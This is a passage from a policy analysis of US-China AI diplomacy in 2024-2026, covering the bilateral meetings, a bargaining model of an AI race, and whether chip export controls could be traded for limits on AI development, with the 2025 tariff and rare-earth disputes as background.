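This explanation does not fit the dates well. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Chinese delegation preferred to talk about chips, and in 2025, when there were no talks because Washington did not want them. Since the United States was ahead throughout, its lead cannot explain why both countries changed their behaviour in 2026.

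Bessent's argument is more plausible if it is about where the race is heading. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". He said some thought they might never catch up. If Chinese leaders came to share that view in the spring, the bargaining model predicts that they would settle for less. But in the autumn Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, judged that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this made cooperation harder. Both men are Americans describing Chinese beliefs. Remler's evidence also comes from engineers, who have a reason to complain about a shortage of chips. Those who decide on treaties may think differently.

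The Fudan researchers draw the opposite conclusion from Bessent's remarks. They say the remarks show the United States publicly accepting China as a peer for the first time, and they cite figures on robots, patents and a narrow gap in one model ranking to question how much of a lead the United States has. Bessent and the researchers each attribute the talks to their own country's strength, and neither offers evidence from inside the other's government.

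What China has signed is also a poor test of the theory. A follower's prospects affect its willingness to accept limits on the race itself, but an incident channel barely changes either side's chance of winning. A follower that fears an accident should therefore accept the channel whether it is catching up or falling behind.

### A trap, or a way to slow the leader?

Sullivan attributes China's behaviour to suspicion of American motives. He said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He helped give them a reason for this suspicion, because he was in charge of national security policy when the United States introduced the chip controls in 2022.

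His account fits Geneva and the angry response to Amodei's essay. It is also consistent with the Lima statement, which China accepted only six months after Geneva, because Lima restricted one use of AI and Sullivan was talking about restrictions on what a country can build. The later agreements don't restrict what a country can build either. American policy has also sustained the suspicion, most recently when the Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has put the Chinese side's question this way: if the United States wants cooperation on frontier safety while restricting access to frontier compute, what would that cooperation look like?

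Dodge and Hochberg conclude nearly the opposite, that China wants AI arms control so it can cheat while the United States obeys the rules and slows down.

September 2026 offered something like a test of whether Beijing mainly wanted to slow the United States. If it did, it had good reason to encourage the head of a leading American laboratory, who had written an essay calling for a slowdown that would have bound American companies first. Beijing attacked the essay instead. Before the summit that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government did not confirm this, but it did not publicly press him for limits either.

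Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China and warned of grave danger if China took the lead, so China might welcome a slowdown proposed without the chip restrictions and the warning. But its response shows that it will not support a proposal just because it slows American companies.

China's own proposals are better evidence for Dodge and Hochberg's argument. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg argue that such a body would let a fast follower slow the leader and spread the leader's technology. The claim about spreading technology is more convincing, because Chinese officials regularly ask for shared technology and an end to what they call monopoly, but much less often ask anyone to stop development.

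Nothing China has agreed with the United States on AI is precise enough for outsiders to prove a violation. Dodge and Hochberg point to an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broke into roughly four. Li had proposed his new organisation only months earlier. The campaign is a good reason not to rely on Chinese statements of principle, though no AI agreement prohibited it.

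### Alarm about Mythos, and confidence in Chinese chips

Fear of the technology fits the timing better than any of these explanations. Both governments had let the dialogue lapse and returned to it within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Sullivan said the American attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks", and Bessent described the month's AI progress as a step change in the power of a single model.

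The Chinese response took longer to develop. Lee wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials first suspected Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then worried that American companies could build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. She expects China to press on with its own AI agents at the same time, because it also sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

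This alarm partly reflects China's position relative to the United States, since a country with a model equivalent to Mythos would have had less to fear from it. Chinese officials took Mythos as a sign that AI had become more dangerous and that the United States had pulled further ahead. In the bargaining model, either change would make China more willing to settle, so its return to the talks does not show which of them mattered.

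The American side is easier to interpret. If interest in limits depended on bargaining position, the United States should have become less interested after its lead recently grew. Instead, the Trump administration became slightly more interested in talks, which the dangers of AI explain better than the lead does.

China's growing confidence in its own chips is the weakest explanation, at least for the AI talks. Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips sold in the country in 2025, according to the Fudan researchers, and China let few H200s in after Washington approved their sale. If China needed American chips less, its diplomats might stop turning every conversation about AI into one about export controls. There are some signs of this. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not a major topic in Beijing, although Trump first said the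 subject had not come up and then said it had.

But confidence might equally make China less willing to sign anything, since a country that is behind has better prospects in the race if it can make its own chips. It is also unclear how confident Chinese leaders are. Lee describes a dispute between security officials, who want American chips to be a short-term stopgap at most, and officials who want the country's AI companies to get the compute they are asking for. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips and is buying few H200s because it wants to build its own. China could be that far behind and still choose to buy few, because a government may accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a rival later.

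### The leader's own reluctance

The United States has been at least as reluctant to sign as China, though most American commentary asks whether China will. The United States let the dialogue lapse in 2025. In May 2026, while officials were reviving it, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race and thought the United States had to speed up to win it.

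Trump has been open about this reasoning. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His administration flatly rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development, citing the race with China. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

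After the same summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules. Perhaps he objects only to global rules and would accept an agreement between two countries. Or he may have been describing a friendly meeting and had no particular rule in mind, which would fit his answer about definitions. Bessent was more consistent, saying that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

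In the bargaining model, a leader behaves this way if it thinks it will probably win and that racing is fairly safe. China's willingness to accept serious limits remains largely untested because, on the public record, the United States has not offered it a limit on training or compute at any of these meetings. Remler warns that Beijing may plead weakness to win concessions, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization, but bargaining over such limits has not yet begun.

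### Why five meetings cannot isolate the effect of position

The effect of being behind on China's willingness to sign is hard to isolate, because several things besides its position had changed at each of these meetings.

| Meeting | What had changed since the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First session | No agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden was about to leave office | Human control over nuclear use |
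| Beijing, May 2026 | New US president, trade truce, Mythos, approval of H200 sales | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | Distillation charges, American calls for a slowdown | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Longer trade truce, tighter rule on rented chips | Human role in major military decisions, by Bessent's account |

The trade truce may matter as much as anything to do with AI. In 2025 the United States and China each discovered how much damage the other could do, through US controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals that many factories need for magnets and electronics. They then spent a year trying to calm the relationship. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and officials preparing a friendly summit need things for their leaders to announce. A hotline is convenient because it requires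 little of either government. China's leverage in rare earths also shows that a country can be behind in AI without being in a weak position overall.

China's estimated lag in AI increased in May, decreased by October and increased again in November, while the list of agreements kept growing. This is only weak evidence against the idea that China signs more when it falls further behind, because the governments prepared each summit for months and outsiders don't know which estimates Chinese leaders saw or believed.

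The five meetings also can't show whether being behind changed what China would discuss and sign, because China was behind at all of them and the United States at none. Any effect of being behind can't be separated from the effects of other things about China that were present every time, such as its history with American sanctions, its secrecy and its system of government. The results vary too little to help, because nothing the two sides agreed to required much of either.

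The nuclear freeze was a more informative case because the United States and the Soviet Union considered the idea in the 1960s and again in the early 1980s, after the advantage had changed sides. An equivalent for AI might be a rule that delays the release of any model that fails an agreed safety test. If the United States proposed this rule now and again after the gap between the two countries had clearly changed, a different answer from China would be better evidence that its position affects what it will accept than another agreement to keep talking would be.

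## Could chip controls be traded for limits on AI?

No US administration has publicly offered China looser chip controls in return for a limit on AI development. Several writers have proposed such an exchange, and others think it would give up the main American advantage. Whether it could work depends on how much China wants the chips and what it could do with them afterwards.

### How the exchange would work

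The United States could offer to loosen its chip controls if China signed an agreement to limit AI, and threaten to tighten them if China refused. If China signed and then cheated, the United States could restore the controls.

In the bargaining model described earlier, a follower with a 30% chance of winning the race expects 0.2 of the prize from racing, after costs of 0.1. It therefore refuses a freeze that leaves it 0.1. If the leader adds relief from chip controls worth 0.2, the follower gets 0.3 by signing and accepts. The leader could instead tighten the controls until racing was worth less to the follower than the freeze.

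The penalty for cheating works only if the leader usually detects it. Suppose secret research would raise the follower's chance to 35%, so that cheating is worth 0.25. A cheating follower also keeps the relief unless the leader catches it. If the leader has a three-in-four chance of catching it, the follower expects 0.25 from secret research and another 0.05 from the chance of keeping the relief. That equals the 0.3 it gets by complying, so the leader's chance of catching it must be higher than three in four to deter cheating.

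Controls can also help the leader even if it never offers to lift them, because they reduce what the follower expects to gain from racing. People who say that chip controls give the United States leverage often mean only this. A government that would never relax the controls still faces a weaker opponent, but it cannot offer relief from them in return for limits on AI.

A restriction has to pass five tests before a government can trade it for a lasting agreement:

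1. The rival values its removal.
2. The government that holds it can deliver the relief.
3. The rival believes the relief will last.
4. The holder can reimpose the restriction if the rival cheats.
5. The relief does not undo the purpose of the agreement.

### Does China want what Washington could offer?

Chinese AI companies want more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also cites his estimate that the restrictions make Chinese companies use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, were short of computing power. He blamed limited capital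 as well as the controls, so easing the controls would not help every company equally.

The Chinese government's wishes are less clear. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* reports that Beijing wanted looser chip controls before the September summit and had separately sought relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory. Yet when Washington agreed to sell H200s, Beijing held up the purchases. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) had argued that the United States was getting little in return for chips that China did not want.

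China's government is unlikely to accept limits on AI in exchange for H200s when it won't let its companies buy them. It may still want relief from other export controls. Imported processors compete with Huawei's, but imported memory and chipmaking tools would help Huawei and its suppliers produce more. Chinese officials who worry about depending on the United States therefore have good reason to prefer the memory and tools, which would help China stop needing American chips. If those officials decide the matter, China will value that kind of relief most.

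### Can a president deliver relief, or carry out a threat?

A president can loosen the controls quickly because BIS, which writes the rules, is part of the executive branch. Congress can make this harder. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would give it 30 days to review sales of advanced chips to China, much as it reviews arms exports. In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) describe a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry, although the two parties once agreed on restricting China. In November, after an espionage scandal at Nvidia, GZERO Media predicted in *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* that Congress would add export controls to the annual defence bill.

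The administration is also divided. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent spent months pushing for the November rule on rented chips, while advisers sceptical of commercial warfare against China slowed it down. He succeeded only hours before leaving for Asia with Trump. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which of these officials would decide whether relief continued.

The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to agree to any deal on chipmaking tools. They would probably welcome looser rules, since they adopted the present ones reluctantly and their companies lost sales. Persuading them to tighten the rules would be harder. The United States imposed its controls without them in October 2022, and they agreed to follow only in January 2023. Even after later additions, their rules remained narrower than the American ones, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers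 the Chinese economy.

Carrying out a threat may hurt a state more than delivering a reward, because its rival can retaliate. In 2025 Xi used China's control of rare earths to make Trump retreat from tariffs above 100% and to stop a proposed rule that would have placed many more Chinese companies under US sanctions. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes both episodes and quotes Kyle Chan's warning that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. At an event covered by Export Compliance Daily (2025), the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said fear of such retaliation had made Washington hesitant about new controls on chipmaking equipment.

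The November rule showed that Washington could still tighten chip controls, but GZERO Media judged that officials had designed it to avoid antagonising China too much. That restraint protects the trade truce but makes a threat of much harsher controls less believable.

### Would China believe that relief would last?

The Iran nuclear deal is the most discouraging precedent. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China and four other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98%. The United States and its partners lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016.

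Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored the American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran lost much of what it had gained. Boeing, for example, had agreed to sell Iran's national airline 80 aircraft, but the US Treasury revoked the licence before Boeing delivered any. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, above the agreed ceiling of 3.67%.

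Iran had some warning. President Barack Obama did not ask the Senate to approve the deal as a treaty, and in March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it. A promise to loosen chip controls would have the same weakness if it rested on a BIS rule. Senate approval would help a little, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties too, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

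China could defend itself against a broken promise better than Iran could. If the United States restored the chip controls without cause, China could cut off rare earths again, so an American president would have more to lose by walking away. This ability to retaliate makes American promises more believable, although it also weakens American threats. China might also ask for most of its relief at the start, as the model predicts for a follower that doubts later relief will come. That relief would then be harder to take back if China cheated.

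Expectations of future conflict also make such a trade harder. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner found that governments are quickest to impose sanctions on countries they expect to clash with again, and that these countries concede the least. A rival fears that a concession will weaken it in the next dispute and encourage more demands, while an ally worries less about both and concedes more easily. In Drezner's comparison of the two Koreas, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976 under American pressure, while North Korea held out until 1994, when the United States promised it reactors and fuel oil.

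China and the United States both expect their rivalry to last, so Drezner's finding suggests that chip controls will extract less from China than their economic cost would imply. The finding also applies to the United States. American officials judge every chip licence partly by how it would affect a war over Taiwan, so they are reluctant to offer China relief that would be harmless between friends. Rivals do sometimes concede, but a bargain is easier when neither side has to give up something it would need in the next dispute.

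### Could Washington take it back?

The United States can stop selling chips to China, but it cannot recover those it has already sold. Under a deal for 600,000 chips in 12 equal quarterly batches, China would have 200,000 chips after a year and would lose the other 400,000 if it broke the agreement. After 11 batches, it would have 550,000 and would lose only 50,000 by cheating. The penalty shrinks with every delivery, so the United States would have to keep offering newer chips for as long as it wanted China to comply.

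Rented compute is much easier to take back, because a data centre can end a customer's access almost at once. Before the November rule, the United States had left Chinese developers largely free to rent advanced chips abroad. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in Hindustan Times, defends this as a deliberate trade-off that drew business away from Chinese chipmakers and might have let Washington see data passing through friendly countries. The column gives no evidence that American agencies did so. Washington could cut off access to rented chips as a penalty at any time, but a Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained on them.

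Chipmaking tools fall between the two. They last many years, but they need spare parts and skilled maintenance, which the supplier's government can cut off. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have argued over whether their citizens may service such machines in China, so Washington could not count on its allies to join in this penalty.

The Iran nuclear deal addressed the political side of this problem by making the return of sanctions the default. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran when Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in 2025. A chip agreement could similarly make each licence expire unless both governments renewed it. Nvidia would then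 have less chance to delay a penalty by lobbying, but China would have more reason to doubt that the supply of chips would last.

Washington would also need to know when to apply the penalty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls alone provide no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale or to detect its diversion through another country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have security features, which could include periodic location checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such features could replace ordinary enforcement and whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology. A location check can reveal that a chip has moved, but not that its owner is using it to train a forbidden model.

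### Would relief undo the deal?

If the United States sold chips to China in exchange for limits on AI, the chips would help China in any later race. This differs from the naval arms control of 1922, when the United States scrapped battleships and Japan's navy gained no ships as a result.

Fearon studied this problem in a 1996 working paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Some goods, such as strategic territory, make their new owner stronger in the next dispute. In 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland, where it had built most of its border fortifications, and less than six months later Germany occupied Prague. Fearon finds that if each concession makes the rival only a little stronger, a state may keep conceding without a war, though it can end up giving away far more than it first intended. If a single concession would make the rival much stronger,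 the state may prefer to fight.

Chips fit this description, and the model shows why renting them differs from selling them. Suppose the leader sells the follower all the chips at the start, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. The chips are worth 0.2 to the follower in ordinary use, and it keeps that value whatever it does next. It gets another 0.1 if it respects the freeze but expects another 0.3 if it breaks the freeze and races, so it takes the chips and races.

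If the leader rents out the same computing power, a follower that breaks the freeze loses access and its chance of winning returns to 30%, so racing is worth 0.2. Respecting the freeze is worth 0.3 (0.1 from the freeze and 0.2 from the rented chips), so the follower complies. The example assumes that the follower learned nothing useful while it had access. This is too optimistic, because a developer could use rented chips to discover better training methods and then apply them at home.

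Supporters of the controls think compute matters too much to trade. Feith (2026), a former US official, told the Senate that compute would probably decide the competition and that Chinese chips were falling further behind American ones, partly because of the controls. Chhabra (2025), who helped design the controls under Biden and now works for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If they are right, selling many chips to China in return for a limit on training would help China break that limit.

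The objection has less force against a narrower agreement. Rules on reporting incidents or testing models for dangerous abilities do not depend on keeping China short of compute. American chips might also help to verify a limit. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, followed by random audits. Inspectors could count registered Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre more easily than chips that Huawei had made without telling them. But China already objects to American testing of the H200, so it would probably resist a registry unless it also covered American data centres.

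| Form of relief | Does China want it? | Who must agree to deliver it? | What could Washington take back? | Effect on China's position in a later race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Companies do, but the government has held up purchases | US government | Future deliveries | Large and lasting |
| Rented chips abroad | Companies do | US government and host countries | All access, at once | Mostly ends with access |
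| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | US and South Korean governments | Future deliveries | Allows more Chinese-made AI chips |
| Chipmaking tools | Probably most of all | US, Dutch and Japanese governments | Future deliveries, parts and servicing | Slow to appear, but the longest-lasting |

No form of relief meets every criterion. Chipmaking tools appeal most to a government that wants independence, but they would also do the most to free China from American pressure. Rented chips are the safest to offer, and Chinese security officials are likely to value them least for the same reason.

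### Keeping the controls off the table

Sullivan, who oversaw the controls as Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". In a later interview with the same publication, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said he had based his policy on the beliefs that China was determined to overtake the United States as the leading power and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other whoever was ahead. He therefore wanted to compete hard while leaving room to cooperate on shared interests.

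The Lima statement on nuclear weapons fits his view, but it required neither side to give up much. If China cannot get any relief from chip controls by accepting a serious limit, the controls give it no reason to accept one, and they make it more suspicious of American safety proposals.

The best defence of Sullivan's refusal to negotiate over chip controls is what happened after he left office. The Trump administration used the controls in trade talks and let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A government that can trade chips for a safety agreement can also trade them for tariff concessions, minerals or cash, which come sooner and win more votes. A strict rule against negotiating prevents such trades, but it also rules out a good safety agreement.

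### Using the lead to slow down

Amodei would use chip controls differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI capabilities are improving faster than companies can make them safe, and proposes three steps to slow down. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, if they could find a way to verify compliance.

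The same essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. NDTV reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He thinks they can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. A seven-month lead would let American companies spend up to seven extra months on safety, and a two-year lead would give them much longer. By extending the lead, tighter controls would therefore let the democracies slow down more, whether or not China agreed to slow down too.

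Amodei wants China to join eventually. In a television interview covered by Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026), he proposed talks on a "speed limit" for AI and compared them to talks between the United States and the Soviet Union when each had 10,000 nuclear missiles aimed at the other. The comparison fits his plan badly because those countries agreed on limits when their forces were roughly equal, while Amodei wants the American lead to grow.

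Chinese critics quickly noticed the tension. In remarks carried by the state-run Global Times and quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei admits that pacing will need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals, but that does not make Amodei's safety argument wrong.

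The Cold War comparison may also mean something different in China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls citing US-Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act, and that it might then attack Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development. This is the preventive logic of the bargaining model, in which a weak follower becomes harder to satisfy if it can still use sabotage.

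In Amodei's favour, a leader with a close rival also has little time for safety, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But pacing may require a smaller lead than Amodei thinks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it could not closely follow American developers. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

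ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China. That would remove one reason to trade away chip controls, since Washington would not need China's consent to slow down. But delaying a release does not slow the research inside a laboratory. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it, if it limited that research directly, for example by reducing compute.

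### Threatening to throttle

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

Chip controls are the most obvious way to slow a rival's AI progress. In the bargaining model, they would lower the follower's chance of winning, while trade restrictions that hurt both sides would raise the cost of racing. Either could make the follower accept a freeze it had refused.

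But China can restrict supplies too, and it may expect Washington to give in first, as happened in 2025. Drezner's finding also suggests that a rival will bear severe economic pain to avoid looking weak in the next dispute. One reply is that mutual vulnerability gives both countries a reason to settle, as it did when they agreed to the trade truce. But that truce exchanged rare earths for lower tariffs, and either government could reverse its concession within weeks. A limit on AI would require China to give up progress that it could not quickly recover.

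China might also sign a deal under threat and later abandon it, much as Japan abandoned the naval limits it signed in 1922. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not tolerate permanent second place, a lasting deal would have to let China gain something over time, and a threat alone does not do that.

### Chips as a benefit of membership

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by a lawyer who once worked for OpenAI, proposes building the exchange into an international organisation. Member states would commit to regulate their most advanced AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe AI (especially with poorer countries), and work together to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of non-members. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology while controlling its military use.

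The controls would give members a reason to comply. Experts from the organisation and from other members would check whether each state enforced the safety standards. A state that broke the standards could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and AI software. In 2024 the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, by O'Keefe's account, so exclusion would have been a serious penalty. Under Belfield's similar Secure Chips Agreement, only states certified by an international AI agency could import advanced chips.

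An offer of chips in exchange for limits on AI would appeal most to countries with no chip industry. It would appeal less to China, whose participation matters most, because China is building its own chip industry. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should extend beyond democracies. The plan also assumes that private companies do most of the advanced development and that governments will regulate them honestly. A government developing military AI would have a strong reason to exempt itself.

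On the fifth test, O'Keefe warns that a member could take shared chips or models and then leave. Some of the benefits O'Keefe lists would reduce this risk, such as subsidised access to finished AI systems and reserved capacity for running them. These would let a member use advanced AI without owning the means to build it, but a large country like China would probably think they made it a customer rather than a partner.

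O'Keefe's plan depends as much on American willingness to accept limits as on Chinese demand for chips. The United States could not ask other countries to regulate advanced AI in exchange for chips unless it accepted the same standards, and the Trump administration has resisted calls to slow American companies.

### A treaty first, or relief first?

Some supporters of chip controls would give them up for a real limit on AI, but only as part of a treaty. They argue that a country does not give up its weapons before arms talks begin, and that China would have less reason to sign if it had equal access to compute. They add that the United States has already suffered the diplomatic damage from the controls since 2022, and that easing them now would not recover China's trust. The model supports the argument against easing the controls before a deal. If early relief raised the follower's chance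 of winning from 30% to 40%, the least it would accept would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

Their opponents reply that leverage is useful only to a government that intends to bargain with it. Biden did not impose the controls to obtain a pause in AI development, and Trump has shown little interest in one. In their view, the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but the two governments have very little trust in each other. The controls also continue to harm relations, since each new restriction gives China another reason to doubt American intentions.

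Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, told Bloomberg in a report published by NDTV that dialogue on sensitive technology first requires mutual political trust. He said China would like the United States to remove "containment measures", including export controls. This position suits China, which would get relief from the controls before promising anything. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute in Washington, argues that an agreement on pacing requires mutual self-interest, not trust. The nuclear treaties are good evidence for that, because the governments that signed them were enemies and relied on satellites and inspectors to check each other's compliance.

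Still, a small concession can sometimes start a negotiation. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The three governments had been discussing a ban for years, so Kennedy's announcement was not the only cause. But the United States gave up little by making it, and Kennedy could have reversed it as soon as another country tested.

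Selling China a large number of chips would not have those qualities. Temporarily letting Chinese companies rent more compute abroad would come closer, if Washington announced in advance what it wanted in return and when the permission would expire. China might still dismiss the offer as too small or too easy to cancel, but the United States would learn something about what China would want in exchange for cooperating, without selling chips it could never get back.

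## What happened when Washington put chip controls on the table?

The United States traded away some of its technology controls in 2025, though not for limits on AI. Between June and December the Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip-design software, suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and reopened sales of two Nvidia chips. In return it sought rare earths, soybean orders and a share of the chip revenue.

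### The H20 and seven metals

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to fit within American limits on chip sales to China. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,400, less than a sixth of an H100's, but its memory is fast. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains that this makes the chip poorly suited to training large models, though it works well for running finished ones for customers.

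In early April 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. China answered with tariffs of its own and began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals. On April 9, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, and that same day the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

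In July, when the administration reversed this decision, officials said for the first time that they had meant the ban as a bargaining chip from the start. That is hard to believe. A bargaining chip works only if the rival knows what it must do to have the restriction lifted, and in April Washington named no conditions for lifting the ban. The ban also had an ordinary security rationale. DeepSeek had shown in January how much a Chinese company could do with limited hardware, and some analysts concluded that the controls should cover chips for running models too.

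### Why the metals gave China leverage

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but separating them is difficult and polluting, and most countries left the work to China. Small amounts of two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong inside hot motors. China accounts for 91% of the world's rare-earth refining and 94% of its magnet production. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a weak source, but they match the International Energy Agency's estimates for 2024.

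China also dominates production of several other minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It mines only 36% of the world's antimony. In December 2024, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's expansion of the chip controls.

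The new licences hurt American manufacturers within weeks. In May 2025 China shipped about 46 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States, 93% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. Trade groups for American carmakers and parts suppliers warned the administration that their members would soon be unable to produce automatic transmissions, power steering and many kinds of sensors.

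Chip controls work much more slowly than magnet restrictions. A Chinese developer that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind over months or years, while a car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop production. In a negotiation that lasts a few weeks, the side whose restriction hurts sooner has the advantage, even if the other side's restriction does more damage in the end. In the bargaining model, China had made going without a deal worse for the United States, which increased the most the United States would concede to get one.

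Licensing is also easier to adjust than a ban. Chinese officials can approve applications quickly, slowly or only for certain customers, without announcing a change of policy. This makes it hard for the United States to show that China has broken a promise.

### Geneva, London and the design software

In May 2025 the United States and China met in Geneva. Each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, and China agreed to ease its rare-earth controls. At about the same time, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export rules. Chinese officials were furious and said the warning undermined the deal. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* leaves open whether the American trade negotiators knew the warning was coming.

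Shipments of magnets stayed low, and later in May the United States restricted more of its own exports. One new control covered chip-design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Another covered ethane, a gas used to make plastics. Ethane has little military use and China could buy it elsewhere, so Just Security concludes that these controls were meant as leverage.

The new controls seem to have worked, at least in the short term. In London in June, China promised more regular exports of critical minerals, and the United States agreed to lift the controls. Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month, still well below normal, and in early July the software companies said they could sell to China again.

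The London deal was the closest to an even exchange in this period, because each side gave back something it had recently taken away. But China kept its licensing system, so it could slow the exports again at any time. The United States had also shown that controls on the chip industry could be part of a trade deal, something earlier administrations had refused to discuss.

### Did the H20 pay for magnets?

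On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences to sell the H20 chip in China. US and Chinese officials disagreed about why the government had made that promise.

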